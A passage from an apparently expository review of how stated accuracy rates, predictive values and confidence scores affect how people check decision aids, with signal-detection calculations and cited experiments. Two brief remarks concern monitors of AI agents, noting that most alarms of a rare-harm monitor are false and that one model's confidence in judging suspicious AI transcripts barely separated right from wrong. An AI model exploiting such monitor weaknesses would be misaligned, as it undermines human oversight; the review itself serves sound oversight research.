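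Yin and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to make their own predictions before they start using a model, so that they learn how accurate they are. This is sensible advice where the right answers are known quickly, but it would be harder to follow in radiology, where the correct reading of a scan may not be known for weeks, if ever.

The experiments measured how often people followed the model, not whether they followed it in the right cases. Following it more often probably raised their accuracy, since nearly all of them were less accurate than the model, but that would not make them better at spotting its mistakes.

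Vendors may be content to state a single overall accuracy rate. Kocielnik and colleagues (2019) built an AI scheduling assistant and tested three ways of setting users' expectations, including an indicator of its accuracy. All three helped preserve users' satisfaction with the imperfect assistant and their acceptance of it. That is a reasonable aim for a scheduling tool, but a reviewer's job is to reject some of what the aid produces.

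It is less clear how far these results apply to conversations with a language model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that experiments on AI advice have mostly used fixed formats, such as yes-or-no cues and short written explanations. An open-ended conversation gives people more evidence of the assistant's competence but also exposes them to its rhetoric, and it was still unknown how people calibrate their trust over many such conversations. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice and no reward for accuracy became far more confident and far less accurate. When paid for correct answers, people sought the advice less and overrode it more, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without AI.

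In the speed-dating experiment, by contrast, a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer did not significantly change how often people followed the model. This may be because the model was better than almost everyone, so following it was already the best way to earn the bonus.

### How long a stated rate lasts

*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (Barg-Walkow and Rogers, 2016) reports two experiments in which people did two tasks at once with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told each participant that the aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, and at the start participants believed the rate they were given. One experiment lasted two days and the other four.

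People who had heard the inflated figure of 90% stopped overestimating the aid's reliability after the first day. Those who had heard 60% underestimated it until the end of each experiment, even after four days of using the aid. Perhaps every mistake seemed to confirm the low figure, while the mistakes surprised people who expected 90% and led them to revise their opinion.

This could weaken the earlier advice to err on the side of pessimism. In Lijo's model of checking, understating an aid's error rate does more harm per output than overstating it by the same factor. But if people discover within a day that an aid is worse than promised, and take much longer to discover that it is better, overstating the error rate could do more harm in total because the mistake lasts longer. That depends on reviewers noticing the aid's errors, which they may not do if they trust it too much to check.

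But the false rates made little difference to how people used the aid. Use generally stayed the same or rose with experience, whichever rate people had heard. Their beliefs differed for days while their behaviour was much the same, the reverse of what happened with the coloured squares.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) re-analyses three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues to study how experience changes people's estimates of an aid's reliability. The re-analysis excluded 20 of the 260 students. The students classified ships using a set of rules, saw an automated recommendation, and then found out the right answer. After each ship, they estimated the chance that the aid's next classification would be correct. In most of the experiments, the aid's true reliability changed without warning. The students' estimates moved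 towards the true figure but lagged behind it, and they depended heavily on the aid's most recent answer.

Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's estimates. A simple learning rule, called the delta rule, moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. In the model that fitted best overall, people keep two such estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. They normally use the slow one, but switch to the fast one if the two differ enough.

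In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average gap needed for a switch was 0.31. If someone with these values thinks an aid is 90% reliable, one error lowers the slow estimate to 87% and the fast one to 59%, which is not quite enough to trigger a switch. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 85% and 38%, and the person switches to the fast estimate of 38%. Yet an aid that is right 90% of the time will make two consecutive errors about once in every hundred pairs, so they are little evidence against the aid. Stating the rate could help by reminding reviewers that an occasional run of errors is normal, but the experiments did not test this.

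Only the third experiment began with a stated rate. The students heard that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, which matched its reliability on their first 40 ships. The fitted starting estimates ranged from 77% to 84% across the three groups, compared with 58% to 78% in the experiments without a stated rate. This suggests that people took the figure into account but discounted it somewhat, although the comparison is across experiments.

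The slow learning rates in the third experiment were between 0.01 and 0.04, so the starting estimate loses half its weight in the slow estimate after 17 to 69 decisions. But each of those decisions came with the right answer. A reviewer who seldom finds out whether the aid was right has little to learn from and may go on believing the stated figure indefinitely.

Even with constant feedback, some people learned very little. In one group, the aid's reliability fell from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then recovered. Among the students in that group whose estimates clearly fit one model better than the others, 47% were best described by a model with no learning. So an employer who states a rate should not count on reviewers to notice when it stops being true.

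Larger swings in reliability may keep people more alert. Dzindolet and colleagues discuss earlier flight-simulation experiments by Parasuraman, Singh and others in which automation did one of three tasks. People overrelied on the automation when its accuracy stayed at 87.5%, and also when it stayed at 56.25%. They monitored it appropriately when its accuracy alternated between the two.

### Separate rates for separate aids

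Reviewers who work with several aids can be told each aid's accuracy rate. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, had people supervise four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. Most of the details are in Shaw's (2022) *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a grant report on what appears to be the same experiment, which had 161 students. Three drones were always right. The fourth was always right for some students and 70% accurate for the others. For each target, students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or simply accept the drone's label.

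Half of the students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response, while the other half got neither. When one drone was inaccurate, the uninformed students trusted and checked all four drones about equally. The informed students' trust matched each drone's accuracy better, but they still trusted the three perfect drones less than they should have. Walliser and colleagues call this spillover from one drone to the others system-wide trust.

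Reports differ on how well the informed students performed. Du and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that disclosure improves performance, while Walliser and colleagues write in their own abstract that informed students with an inaccurate drone were less accurate and more inclined to check. They are probably comparing these students with informed students whose drones were all perfect. Shaw reports that informed students did slightly better than uninformed students with the same faulty drone, but concludes that their better-calibrated trust did not improve performance. Informed students always received the rates and the feedback together, so we also cannot tell which of them improved the students' trust.

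Still, the separate rates showed that only one drone needed checking, which an average for all four would have hidden.

### The mistakes of a reliable aid

A high accuracy rate gives reviewers a good reason to check less, so they may miss more of the mistakes that remain. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing people the aid's reasoning solves this problem. Each of their 193 participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles for 120 missions.

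An aid called the Recommender scored the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, and proposed one vehicle as Plan A. Participants had 60 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle. They also had to say whether the aid's information was accurate, since it sometimes overlooked or miscalculated the effect of a condition such as a thunderstorm. The aid was reliable on 90% of missions for some participants and on 65% for the others. Within each group, half saw only the final scores and comparisons, and half also saw which conditions the aid had included and how much each had changed the score.

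The participants never heard these percentages. The instructions described the better aid as "highly reliable" but not perfect, and the worse one as "only reasonably reliable". Everyone also got feedback after each mission. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of a vague description and direct experience, not the effect of a stated number alone.

The aid's calculations helped people to use the less reliable aid. Without them, people scored lower on missions where Plan A was right if they had the 65% aid. With them, there was no significant difference between the two aids. (To score, participants had to judge the information correctly as well as choose the right plan. The result also held on the 90 missions that were identical for both groups.)

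But the calculations do not seem to have helped people catch the better aid's mistakes. Among people with the 90% aid, those who saw the calculations rejected 65% of wrong plans, and those who did not rejected 67%. People who saw the calculations with the 65% aid rejected 76%. Correct decisions were also faster with the better aid, averaging 14.3 seconds compared with 17.2, which fits the idea that people were checking less.

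The difference between 76% and 65% is weak evidence. It was significant in a planned comparison (p = 0.02), but across the whole experiment reliability did not significantly affect how often people rejected wrong plans (p = 0.11) or interact significantly with transparency (p = 0.12). The lower rejection rate also doesn't mean that the more reliable aid left people worse off. If wrong plans made up the same share of unreliable missions in both groups, people with the 90% aid accepted fewer than half as many wrong plans in total.

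*Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people with more trust in an AI fact-checking system agreed with its advice more often (r = 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29). One participant said they had checked the system's claims because they didn't trust it. These correlations don't show that raising people's trust would make them neglect the evidence, but they suggest how a high stated accuracy rate could have that effect.

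### What a single rate can improve

Even a reviewer who used an overall rate perfectly might not get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of a case, sees the aid's yes-or-no answer, and has no time to check further. Assume too that both answers are equally common, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the aid's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's. The best policy with a 90% accurate aid is then to accept its answer unless the reviewer, based on that impression alone, is more than 90% sure it is wrong. With a 60% accurate aid, the threshold is 60%.

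The table shows the results, calculated with the normal curves of signal detection theory, for a reviewer who would be right 75% of the time working alone.

| Aid's true accuracy | Accuracy the reviewer believes | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 35% | 76% | 1.35 | −0.30 |
| 60% | 90% | 99% | 83% | 66% | 1.35 | −1.63 |
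| 90% | 60% | 84% | 35% | 82% | 1.35 | −0.30 |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 83% | 91% | 1.35 | −1.63 |

Knowing the true rate raises reviewers' accuracy by nine or ten percentage points here, a large gain from one sentence of briefing. All of the gain comes from a change in the acceptance tendency (c), since discrimination (d′) stays the same. The ideal reviewer of the 90% aid still accepts 83% of its mistakes, because any stricter policy would lower the reviewer's accuracy. Real reviewers will usually be less accurate than the ideal one. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, note that people working with decision aids often fall short of the statistically ideal combination of human and aid.

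A low stated rate might help reviewers tell an aid's right answers from its wrong ones by prompting them to check further, if they can. People using the "only reasonably reliable" aid rejected 76% of its wrong plans, possibly for this reason, but they had also seen the aid fail many times. In the drone experiment, four separate rates plus feedback made trust better calibrated but hardly improved performance. The speed-dating experiments isolated the effect of a single stated rate most cleanly, and they show only that people followed the model more when the rate was higher. There is therefore fairly good evidence that an overall rate can change how willing reviewers are to accept an aid's answers, but only weak evidence that it helps them recognise its mistakes.

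## Rates broken down by type of error

An overall accuracy rate combines two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. A reviewer who knew how common each was could check the aid's alerts more carefully than the cases it did not flag, or the reverse. There are two ways to break down the errors, and reviewers can use one far more easily than the other.

### Four rates from the same four counts

The invented CT tool's 90 hits, 10 misses, 54 false alarms and 846 correct rejections give four rates:

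| Rate | Formula | CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 90/100 = 90% |
| Correct rejection rate | correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms) | 846/900 = 94% |
| Positive predictive value | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 90/144 = 62.5% |
| Negative predictive value | correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) | 846/856 = 98.8% |

Doctors call the first two rates sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it doesn't flag. The predictive values start from the tool's output, such as the share of flagged scans that show a bleed. A radiologist looking at a flagged scan knows the tool's output but not whether there is a bleed, so they need the predictive value.

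The tool is wrong on 6.4% of scans overall. A radiologist who is also given the predictive values knows that it is wrong on 37.5% of the scans it flags but only 1.2% of those it doesn't. The 144 flagged scans contain 54 of the tool's 64 errors, so checking them is the quickest way to find errors. The other ten errors are all missed bleeds, so checking the flagged scans isn't necessarily the best way to protect patients.

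### Bayes' rule and the airport alarm

Bayes' rule converts the first pair of rates into the second. If H is the hit rate, C the correct rejection rate and b the base rate (how common the problem is among all cases), then:

positive predictive value = Hb / [Hb + (1 − C)(1 − b)]

negative predictive value = C(1 − b) / [C(1 − b) + (1 − H)b]

Du and colleagues give the example of an airport security officer whose scanner has a 95% hit rate and a 95% correct rejection rate. One bag in 100 contains a threat. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real threat is (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 16%.

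Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 495. So 95 of its 590 alarms are correct.

The same scanner gives very different predictive values at other base rates:

| Bags with a threat | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 16% | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 99.995% |

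When an aid looks for something rare, most of its alarms will be false unless its correct rejection rate is extremely high. This also applies to a monitor that flags harmful actions by an AI agent.

A predictive value therefore holds only for the base rate used to calculate it. If the CT tool moved from a clinic where one scan in ten showed a bleed to one where one in 100 did, and kept its hit rate and correct rejection rate, the chance that a flag was right would fall from 62.5% to 13%. A vendor cannot print a single predictive value in the manual that applies to every hospital.

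A bad aid can also have a high negative predictive value. At the airport, where 99% of bags are harmless, a broken scanner that never sounded an alarm would have a negative predictive value of 99% but a hit rate of zero. An employer deciding whether to buy the scanner should ask for the hit rate, even if the officer at the belt has little use for it.

### Why people confuse the two

Du and colleagues give several reasons why people struggle to convert one kind of rate into the other. People may not know the base rate, or may know it but ignore it (base-rate neglect). They may also mistake the chance of an alarm given a threat for the chance of a threat given an alarm, because both seem to describe how well the alarm identifies threats. This mistake is easy to make when an alarm is described as "95% accurate".

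*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) discusses breast cancer screening with a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 1%. Only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer. Even physicians who try to estimate this figure often give the sensitivity instead, or the difference between the sensitivity and the specificity.

Counts are considerably easier to interpret than probabilities. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians worked out predictive values for four diagnostic problems. They got 10% right when given probabilities and 46% right when given natural frequencies, which are counts such as 95 real threats among 590 alarms. Counts already include the base rate, so the physicians only had to divide one number by a total, though they still got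 more than half of the answers wrong.

### Three ways to describe the same detector

The most direct comparison of these figures comes from an experiment by Du and colleagues, in which 60 university students did two tasks at once. In each ten-second trial, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair. They could also switch to a second display with four drone photographs, one of which might contain a person, who counted as a threat. They could see only one display at a time, and each switch took half a second.

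An automated detector announced "Danger" if it recognised a threat and otherwise stayed silent. The students could accept its output or switch displays to check. They earned up to ten points per trial for tracking and up to five for detection, and slower reports of a threat earned fewer points.

Each student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. One group learned the overall accuracy rate, another the two predictive values, and the third the hit rate and correct rejection rate. The researchers explained the figures, had the students calculate an example correctly, and kept the figures on screen throughout. Threats appeared in 30% of trials, but the students weren't told this.

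| | Overall rate | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less reliable detector** | | | |
| Stated figures | 74% | 54% for alerts, 92% for silences | 87% and 69% |
| Silences left unchecked | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Alerts followed unchecked | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Detection accuracy | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Total points per trial (of 15) | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
| **More reliable detector** | | | |
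| Stated figures | 90% | 78% for alerts, 97% for silences | 93% and 89% |
| Silences left unchecked | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Alerts followed unchecked | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Detection accuracy | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Total points per trial (of 15) | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |

The figures mattered most when the detector was silent. With the less reliable detector, students who knew the predictive values accepted its silence without checking far more often than either of the other groups did. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed alerts without checking, in detection accuracy or in trust.

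The gain came in the tracking task, which the detector did not help with directly. Students who had the hit rate and correct rejection rate kept leaving the tracking display to check silences that were nearly always right, and they scored significantly fewer points in total than either other group. Students with predictive values checked far fewer silences than those with the single overall rate, but did not score significantly more. Du and colleagues sensibly advise against stating hit and correct rejection rates on their own. Their results give much weaker grounds for preferring predictive values to an overall rate.

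The third group behaved as we would expect if they had read their figures as predictive values. Someone who takes a 69% correct rejection rate to mean that silences are right 69% of the time will check a lot of them, although 92% are right. Someone who makes the same mistake with the 87% hit rate will be too ready to follow alerts. With both detectors, this group followed more alerts unchecked than the predictive-value group did, but the differences were not significant. If this explanation is correct, defining the rates carefully and making people calculate one was not enough to prevent the confusion.

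Schuler re-analysed the same data and found that many students had followed all-or-nothing policies, which the averages do not show. In the second half of the block with the less reliable detector, 14 of the 20 students given predictive values left at least 90% of silences unchecked, compared with two of those given the overall rate and five of those given hit and correct rejection rates. In that last group, the number who checked at least 90% of silences rose from six in the first half to eleven in the second. If these students had misunderstood the rates, fifty trials with feedback did not correct the misunderstanding.

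### Should checking match the predictive value?

Du and colleagues call the predictive values a gold standard for behaviour. They reason that if the aid is right 97% of the time when it stays silent, people should leave 97% of those cases unchecked, so they consider the observed rate of 91% close to ideal. They likewise reason that the airport officer would need to check only 16 of every 100 alarms.

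But the officer doesn't know which 16 alarms are real. An officer who checks 16 at random will find two or three of the 16 threats and let the rest through. This is probability matching again, applied to checks instead of responses. If all alarms look alike, the officer should check all of them or none, depending on how long a check takes and how much harm a missed threat does. If the threat could be a bomb, the officer should surely check them all.

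The break-even error rate has the same logic, and it works for Du and colleagues' experiment too. If p is the predictive value, G the points gained by correcting a wrong output and K the tracking points lost by checking, a check is worth making only if:

(1 − p) × G > K

G was at most five points, because the only penalty for an error was the points the students failed to earn. K was about four. In the pilot study, people's tracking scores fell by an average of 3.7 points per trial when they had to do both tasks. In a later experiment with the same simulation, Schuler found that tracking scores were 3.97 points lower in trials where people checked.

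Checking a silence from the less reliable detector therefore gained about 0.4 points (0.08 × 5) and lost four. The best policy with either detector was to leave all silences unchecked, not 92% or 97% of them. The group with predictive values still did best by this standard, because it came closest to leaving 100% unchecked.

That ranking depends on the scoring. If students had also lost 100 points for each missed threat, G would be 105, and checking a silence from the less reliable detector would gain about eight points and lose four. The students should then have checked every silence from that detector, and those given the hit rate and correct rejection rate, who checked the most, would have come closest. They should still have checked none from the more reliable detector. Leaving 84% of silences unchecked helped the score in this game, but it might be reckless in a real search for threats.

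The standard also changes the conclusion about alerts. Checking an alert from the less reliable detector gained at most 0.46 × 5, or 2.3 points, on average, so it wasn't worthwhile either. Following all of these alerts was slightly better than ignoring them, since just over half were right. Yet students who were told the predictive values followed only 18% of them without checking, the lowest share of any group. Perhaps a 54% chance that an alert is right seems like a good reason to check it, whether or not checking is worthwhile. Some students also said they found the tracking task boring and preferred to check the photographs.

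### Predictive values compared with no information

Du and colleagues gave every participant some kind of rate, so their experiment cannot show that any of the rates was better than none. An earlier experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) included an uninformed group. As Schuler describes it, participants had to tell friend from enemy, either alone or with a combat identification aid that was 67% or 80% reliable. When the aid identified a soldier as a friend, it was always right. When it answered "unknown", the soldier could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The half of the participants who were told how often the "unknown" response was correct relied on the aid more appropriately than the others.

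This aid was well suited to such a disclosure because one of its two responses needed no checking. Only the other was uncertain, and a single predictive value described that uncertainty.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then tested four ways of showing predictive values for the same task, using either a pie chart or a random mesh pattern in either an integrated or a separate display. According to Du and colleagues, people relied on the aid more appropriately and discriminated better with the integrated display and with the mesh. Better discrimination is a rare result in this field. Because the study only compared displays with each other, it shows that the format matters but doesn't measure how much people gained from having the figures.

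Schuler's own comparison with an uninformed group was less encouraging. It used the drone simulation with 78 students and 100 trials. One group received no rates, another received predictive values as percentages, and the third received them as frequencies. In the first 25 trials, the groups left 28%, 29% and 48% of silences unchecked, in that order. In the last 25, they left 42%, 51% and 54% unchecked. Over the whole experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they left silences unchecked (p = 0.13) or in how often they followed alerts without checking. The data for the uninformed group also came from a previous experiment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

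The effect was probably small for two reasons. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so the uninformed group could work out roughly how good the detector was. The two predictive values were also similar, at 67% for alerts and 75% for silences, so knowing them separately gave the students little reason to treat the two outputs differently. The values in the earlier experiment, 54% and 92%, gave a stronger reason to do so.

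People can evidently learn a good deal about predictive values from experience. Schuler pooled 22 studies of people who used an imperfect detector while doing another task. As the positive predictive value rose, people followed more alerts without checking, and as the negative predictive value rose, they left more silences unchecked. They followed alerts more often than they checked them once about 70% of alerts were right. For silences, the figure was about 60%. Both figures are rough because only three studies measured how often people checked alerts and only two measured how often they checked silences.

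People seem to react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler cites, lowering the positive predictive value from 90% to 70% made people follow alerts without checking roughly 25% less. Lowering the negative predictive value from 98% to 93% had about the same effect on how often they accepted silences without checking. Gérard and Manzey attribute this to a wish to avoid errors of omission. But the two changes are similar when measured by errors. The share of alerts that were wrong tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were wrong grew three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. People may have been responding to these ratios, as they would in Lijo's model of checking. If so, an employer might do better to tell reviewers that one silence in 14 is wrong than that 93% are right.

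### Warning people about false alarms

Many detection aids are designed to err toward false alarms because a miss would be much worse. An employer might want to warn reviewers about this so that the false alarms don't discourage them from using the aid. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested such a warning with 70 people who looked for naval mines in sonar images.

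Half of the images contained a mine. In two blocks of 100 images, an aid drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. It was right on 83% of images in both blocks, but its errors differed:

| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (of 50 images without a mine) | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) |
| Misses (of 50 images with a mine) | 11 (22%) | 5 (10%) |
| Alerts that were right | 87% | 79% |
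| Silences that were right | 80% | 88% |

Before each of these blocks, the informed group was told the aid's setting and false-alarm rate, while the uninformed group was not. Participants got feedback on their answers only in a training block, so the uninformed group had little chance to work out the rate for themselves.

People who heard the rate trusted the aid more, and they trusted it equally at both settings, so the number itself seems to have made little difference. Hearing someone speak frankly about the aid's faults may have been enough.

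The warning did have some effect on behaviour. When the aid raised more alerts, uninformed people's response bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01, meaning that they became readier to report a mine. The informed group's bias fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. This steadier bias is probably an improvement, because mines were equally common in both blocks and only the aid's tendency to raise alerts had changed.

The disclosure raised people's trust in the aid but did not make them better at finding mines, since discrimination was no higher in the informed group. The aid itself was of doubtful value. By the second of two blocks without it, participants were right on 84% of images, compared with 81% and 82% in the blocks with it. Their discrimination with the aid at the high false-alarm setting was also significantly worse than in that unaided block.

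The briefing script also misstated the false-alarm rate. It gave the rate as 12% or 24% of "the trials", but these were shares of the images without a mine. As a share of all images, the rates were 6% and 12%, so anyone who took the script literally expected twice as many false alarms as the aid produced. Confusing the two denominators makes these rates hard to use, and if researchers who specialise in signal detection can do it, employers who write such briefings will too.

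In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had people do tracking and fuel management while automation watched a set of gauges and corrected abnormal readings. When the automation failed to correct one, the person had to step in. Participants were told that the automation's reliability was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", which in this task meant its hit rate. Du and colleagues and Schuler both cite the experiment as one in which the disclosure brought no benefit.

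Bagheri and Jamieson's own abstract reports the opposite. Participants who had the information detected significantly more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and high, a condition in which people usually detect failures poorly. They also seemed to divide their attention more efficiently. This is only moderate evidence for the disclosure, because the uninformed participants came from previous experiments. The informed participants also learned how reliability depended on the context, so the benefit may not have come from the rate alone. Still, the experiment is not evidence that hit rates are useless.

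### When the errors lean one way

Two aids can have the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes. Von Felten and colleagues created such a pair for an online experiment with 46 people in the United Kingdom, who diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One AI tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, while the other was trained mostly on dengue cases and so diagnosed dengue too often. Participants saw 60 cases with each tool, and the researchers chose the cases so that each tool was right on exactly half.

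Both tools therefore had an overall accuracy rate of 50%, but people used them differently. When their own first answer was wrong and the tool's was right, they switched to the tool's answer 55% of the time with the balanced tool and 12% with the dengue-prone one. When their own answer was right and the tool's was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced tool and 75% with the dengue-prone one. They apparently noticed that something was wrong with the dengue-prone tool and rejected most of its advice, good and bad.

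It still influenced them. Advice from the balanced tool lowered people's odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the dengue-prone tool raised those odds by more than half. As the cases went on, people using the dengue-prone tool also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice.

The instructions told all participants that colds were the most prevalent human disease and that dengue was "very rare", with six locally acquired cases in Europe. Von Felten and colleagues used words instead of numbers to make the base rates easy to grasp. They conclude that people took the rarity of dengue into account at first and that the biased tool then made them neglect it.

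The first half of that conclusion is generous. Before any advice, the odds of choosing dengue over a cold were 0.63, far too high for a disease with six local cases in a continent when the symptoms did not distinguish the diseases well. However, the researchers drew the cases from a set with equal numbers of each disease, so someone who judged only by the symptoms would have been right to diagnose dengue fairly often. It is hard to call people's answers mistakes when the stated base rates did not describe the cases they saw.

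Nobody in the experiment learned how either tool tended to err. A separate predictive value for each diagnosis could have shown people which of the dengue-prone tool's answers to doubt, so they would not have had to doubt them all.

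## Showing the aid's confidence in each case

Predictive values could have shown people which of the dengue-prone tool's diagnoses to doubt. Confidence information can be more precise because it can differ between two outputs of the same kind. The CT tool's flags are right 62.5% of the time, but the tool might give one flagged scan a 95% chance of showing a bleed and another only 30%. A radiologist with time to examine only one closely should choose the 30% scan.

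Showing the aid's confidence in each case works only if that confidence tends to be lower when the aid is wrong, and if the reviewer can judge the doubtful cases, either from their own knowledge or by finding more evidence.

### What confidence could add

In the earlier calculation, knowing the aid's overall accuracy changed the ideal reviewer's acceptance tendency but not their discrimination. Confidence information can improve discrimination too, even if the reviewer has no time for further checks. Suppose an aid answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. It shows 95% confidence for 500 answers, of which 475 are right, and 65% for the other 500, of which 325 are right. As before, the reviewer is right 75% of the time working alone, but now uses each answer's confidence as the threshold for rejecting it.

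| What the reviewer knows | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (80%) | 96% | 64% | 84% | 1.35 |
| Confidence in each answer (95% or 65%) | 95% | 48% | 86% | 1.66 |

The reviewer who sees the aid's confidence accepts nearly all of the answers given with 95% confidence and is much more selective about the others, which contain 175 of the 200 errors. This reviewer accepts far fewer wrong answers than one who doesn't see the confidence, and rejects hardly any more right ones.

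Seeing the aid's confidence doesn't help a reviewer who cannot judge the questions at all. Even the 65% answers are better than a coin toss, so this reviewer should still accept all 1,000 answers and will be right on 800.

The gain is larger for a reviewer who can check answers thoroughly but has time for only half of them. Checking a random half would uncover about 100 errors, while checking the 65% answers would uncover 175.

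### A calibrated score can be useless

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right. For example, 80% of the outputs marked 80% should be right. A calibrated score can still be no help in finding errors. The table compares three scores for the same 1,000 answers.

| | Shown for the 500 answers with 25 errors | Shown for the 500 answers with 175 errors | Calibrated? | AUROC |
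|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Score B | 95% | 65% | Yes | 0.73 |
| Score C | 99% | 90% | No | 0.73 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

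Score A just repeats the overall accuracy rate, so no correction can make it useful. Score C is overconfident, and a reviewer who took its 90% literally would check too little. But score C identifies the doubtful answers as well as score B does, and anyone with a record of past answers could correct its figures.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found something close to score A in a real system. They compared 39 ways of measuring the confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On 191 questions from eight datasets, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.81. On 306 transcripts in which the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, the best measure had an AUROC of only 0.52. After recalibration, that measure was off by five percentage points on average, so a reviewer would have seen fairly well-calibrated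 percentages that were almost no help in deciding which judgments to doubt. Most of the measures required repeated answers, which Xu and colleagues had for only 30 of the transcripts, but the score available for all 306 did no better.

A score can also be informative on familiar cases but fail on unfamiliar ones. For example, a CT tool trained at one hospital could be very confident about a condition that was absent from its training data. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, distinguish two reasons for an aid to be uncertain. The case may be ambiguous, like a picture without enough detail to tell two known types of vehicle apart, or it may be unlike anything in the training data, like a vehicle with a new camouflage pattern. They argue that aids for high-stakes decisions should report both ambiguity and unfamiliarity.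 To report unfamiliarity, the aid must estimate how far a case lies from its training data, a problem they describe as not fully solved at the time.

### Pilots and icing

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the best-known experiment in favour of confidence information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots with the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

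Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that pilots who saw the confidence display were less prone to automation bias. But many of them reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, so they also rejected it when it was right.

That policy made sense, because the aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence and only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. If pilots had only two responses to choose from, doing the opposite of the low-confidence advice was right 75% of the time. Few aids are likely to work like this, because a developer who knew that certain advice was wrong 75% of the time would reverse it. The experiment is good evidence that professionals notice and use a confidence display, but they may gain less from a more typical one.

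### Labels that were honest but did not help

Tatasciore and colleagues tested a more typical case, in which low-confidence advice was still right more often than not. Their 131 students did the same kind of vehicle-selection task that Gegoff and colleagues used, with 200 missions each and at most 25 seconds per mission. The aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. For 67 students, each recommendation came with a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which the instructions explained meant 90% and 60%. All students got feedback after every mission.

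The labels were perfectly calibrated and quite informative. Each label appeared on half the missions, and the "somewhat confident" half contained 80% of the wrong recommendations. Their AUROC was 0.70. The students could also judge the missions themselves, since they had been right on 83% of them in unaided practice.

Yet the labels had no significant effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Students with labels had a d′ of 1.98, and those without had 1.99. The next table shows that the students did pay attention to the labels. Its last two rows give the results, calculated as before, for an ideal reviewer who would also be right 83% of the time working alone.

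| | No label | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 75% | 60% | 90% |
| Students: right advice accepted | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Students: wrong advice rejected | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| Ideal reviewer: right advice accepted | 94% | 88% | 98% |
| Ideal reviewer: wrong advice rejected | 65% | 77% | 42% |

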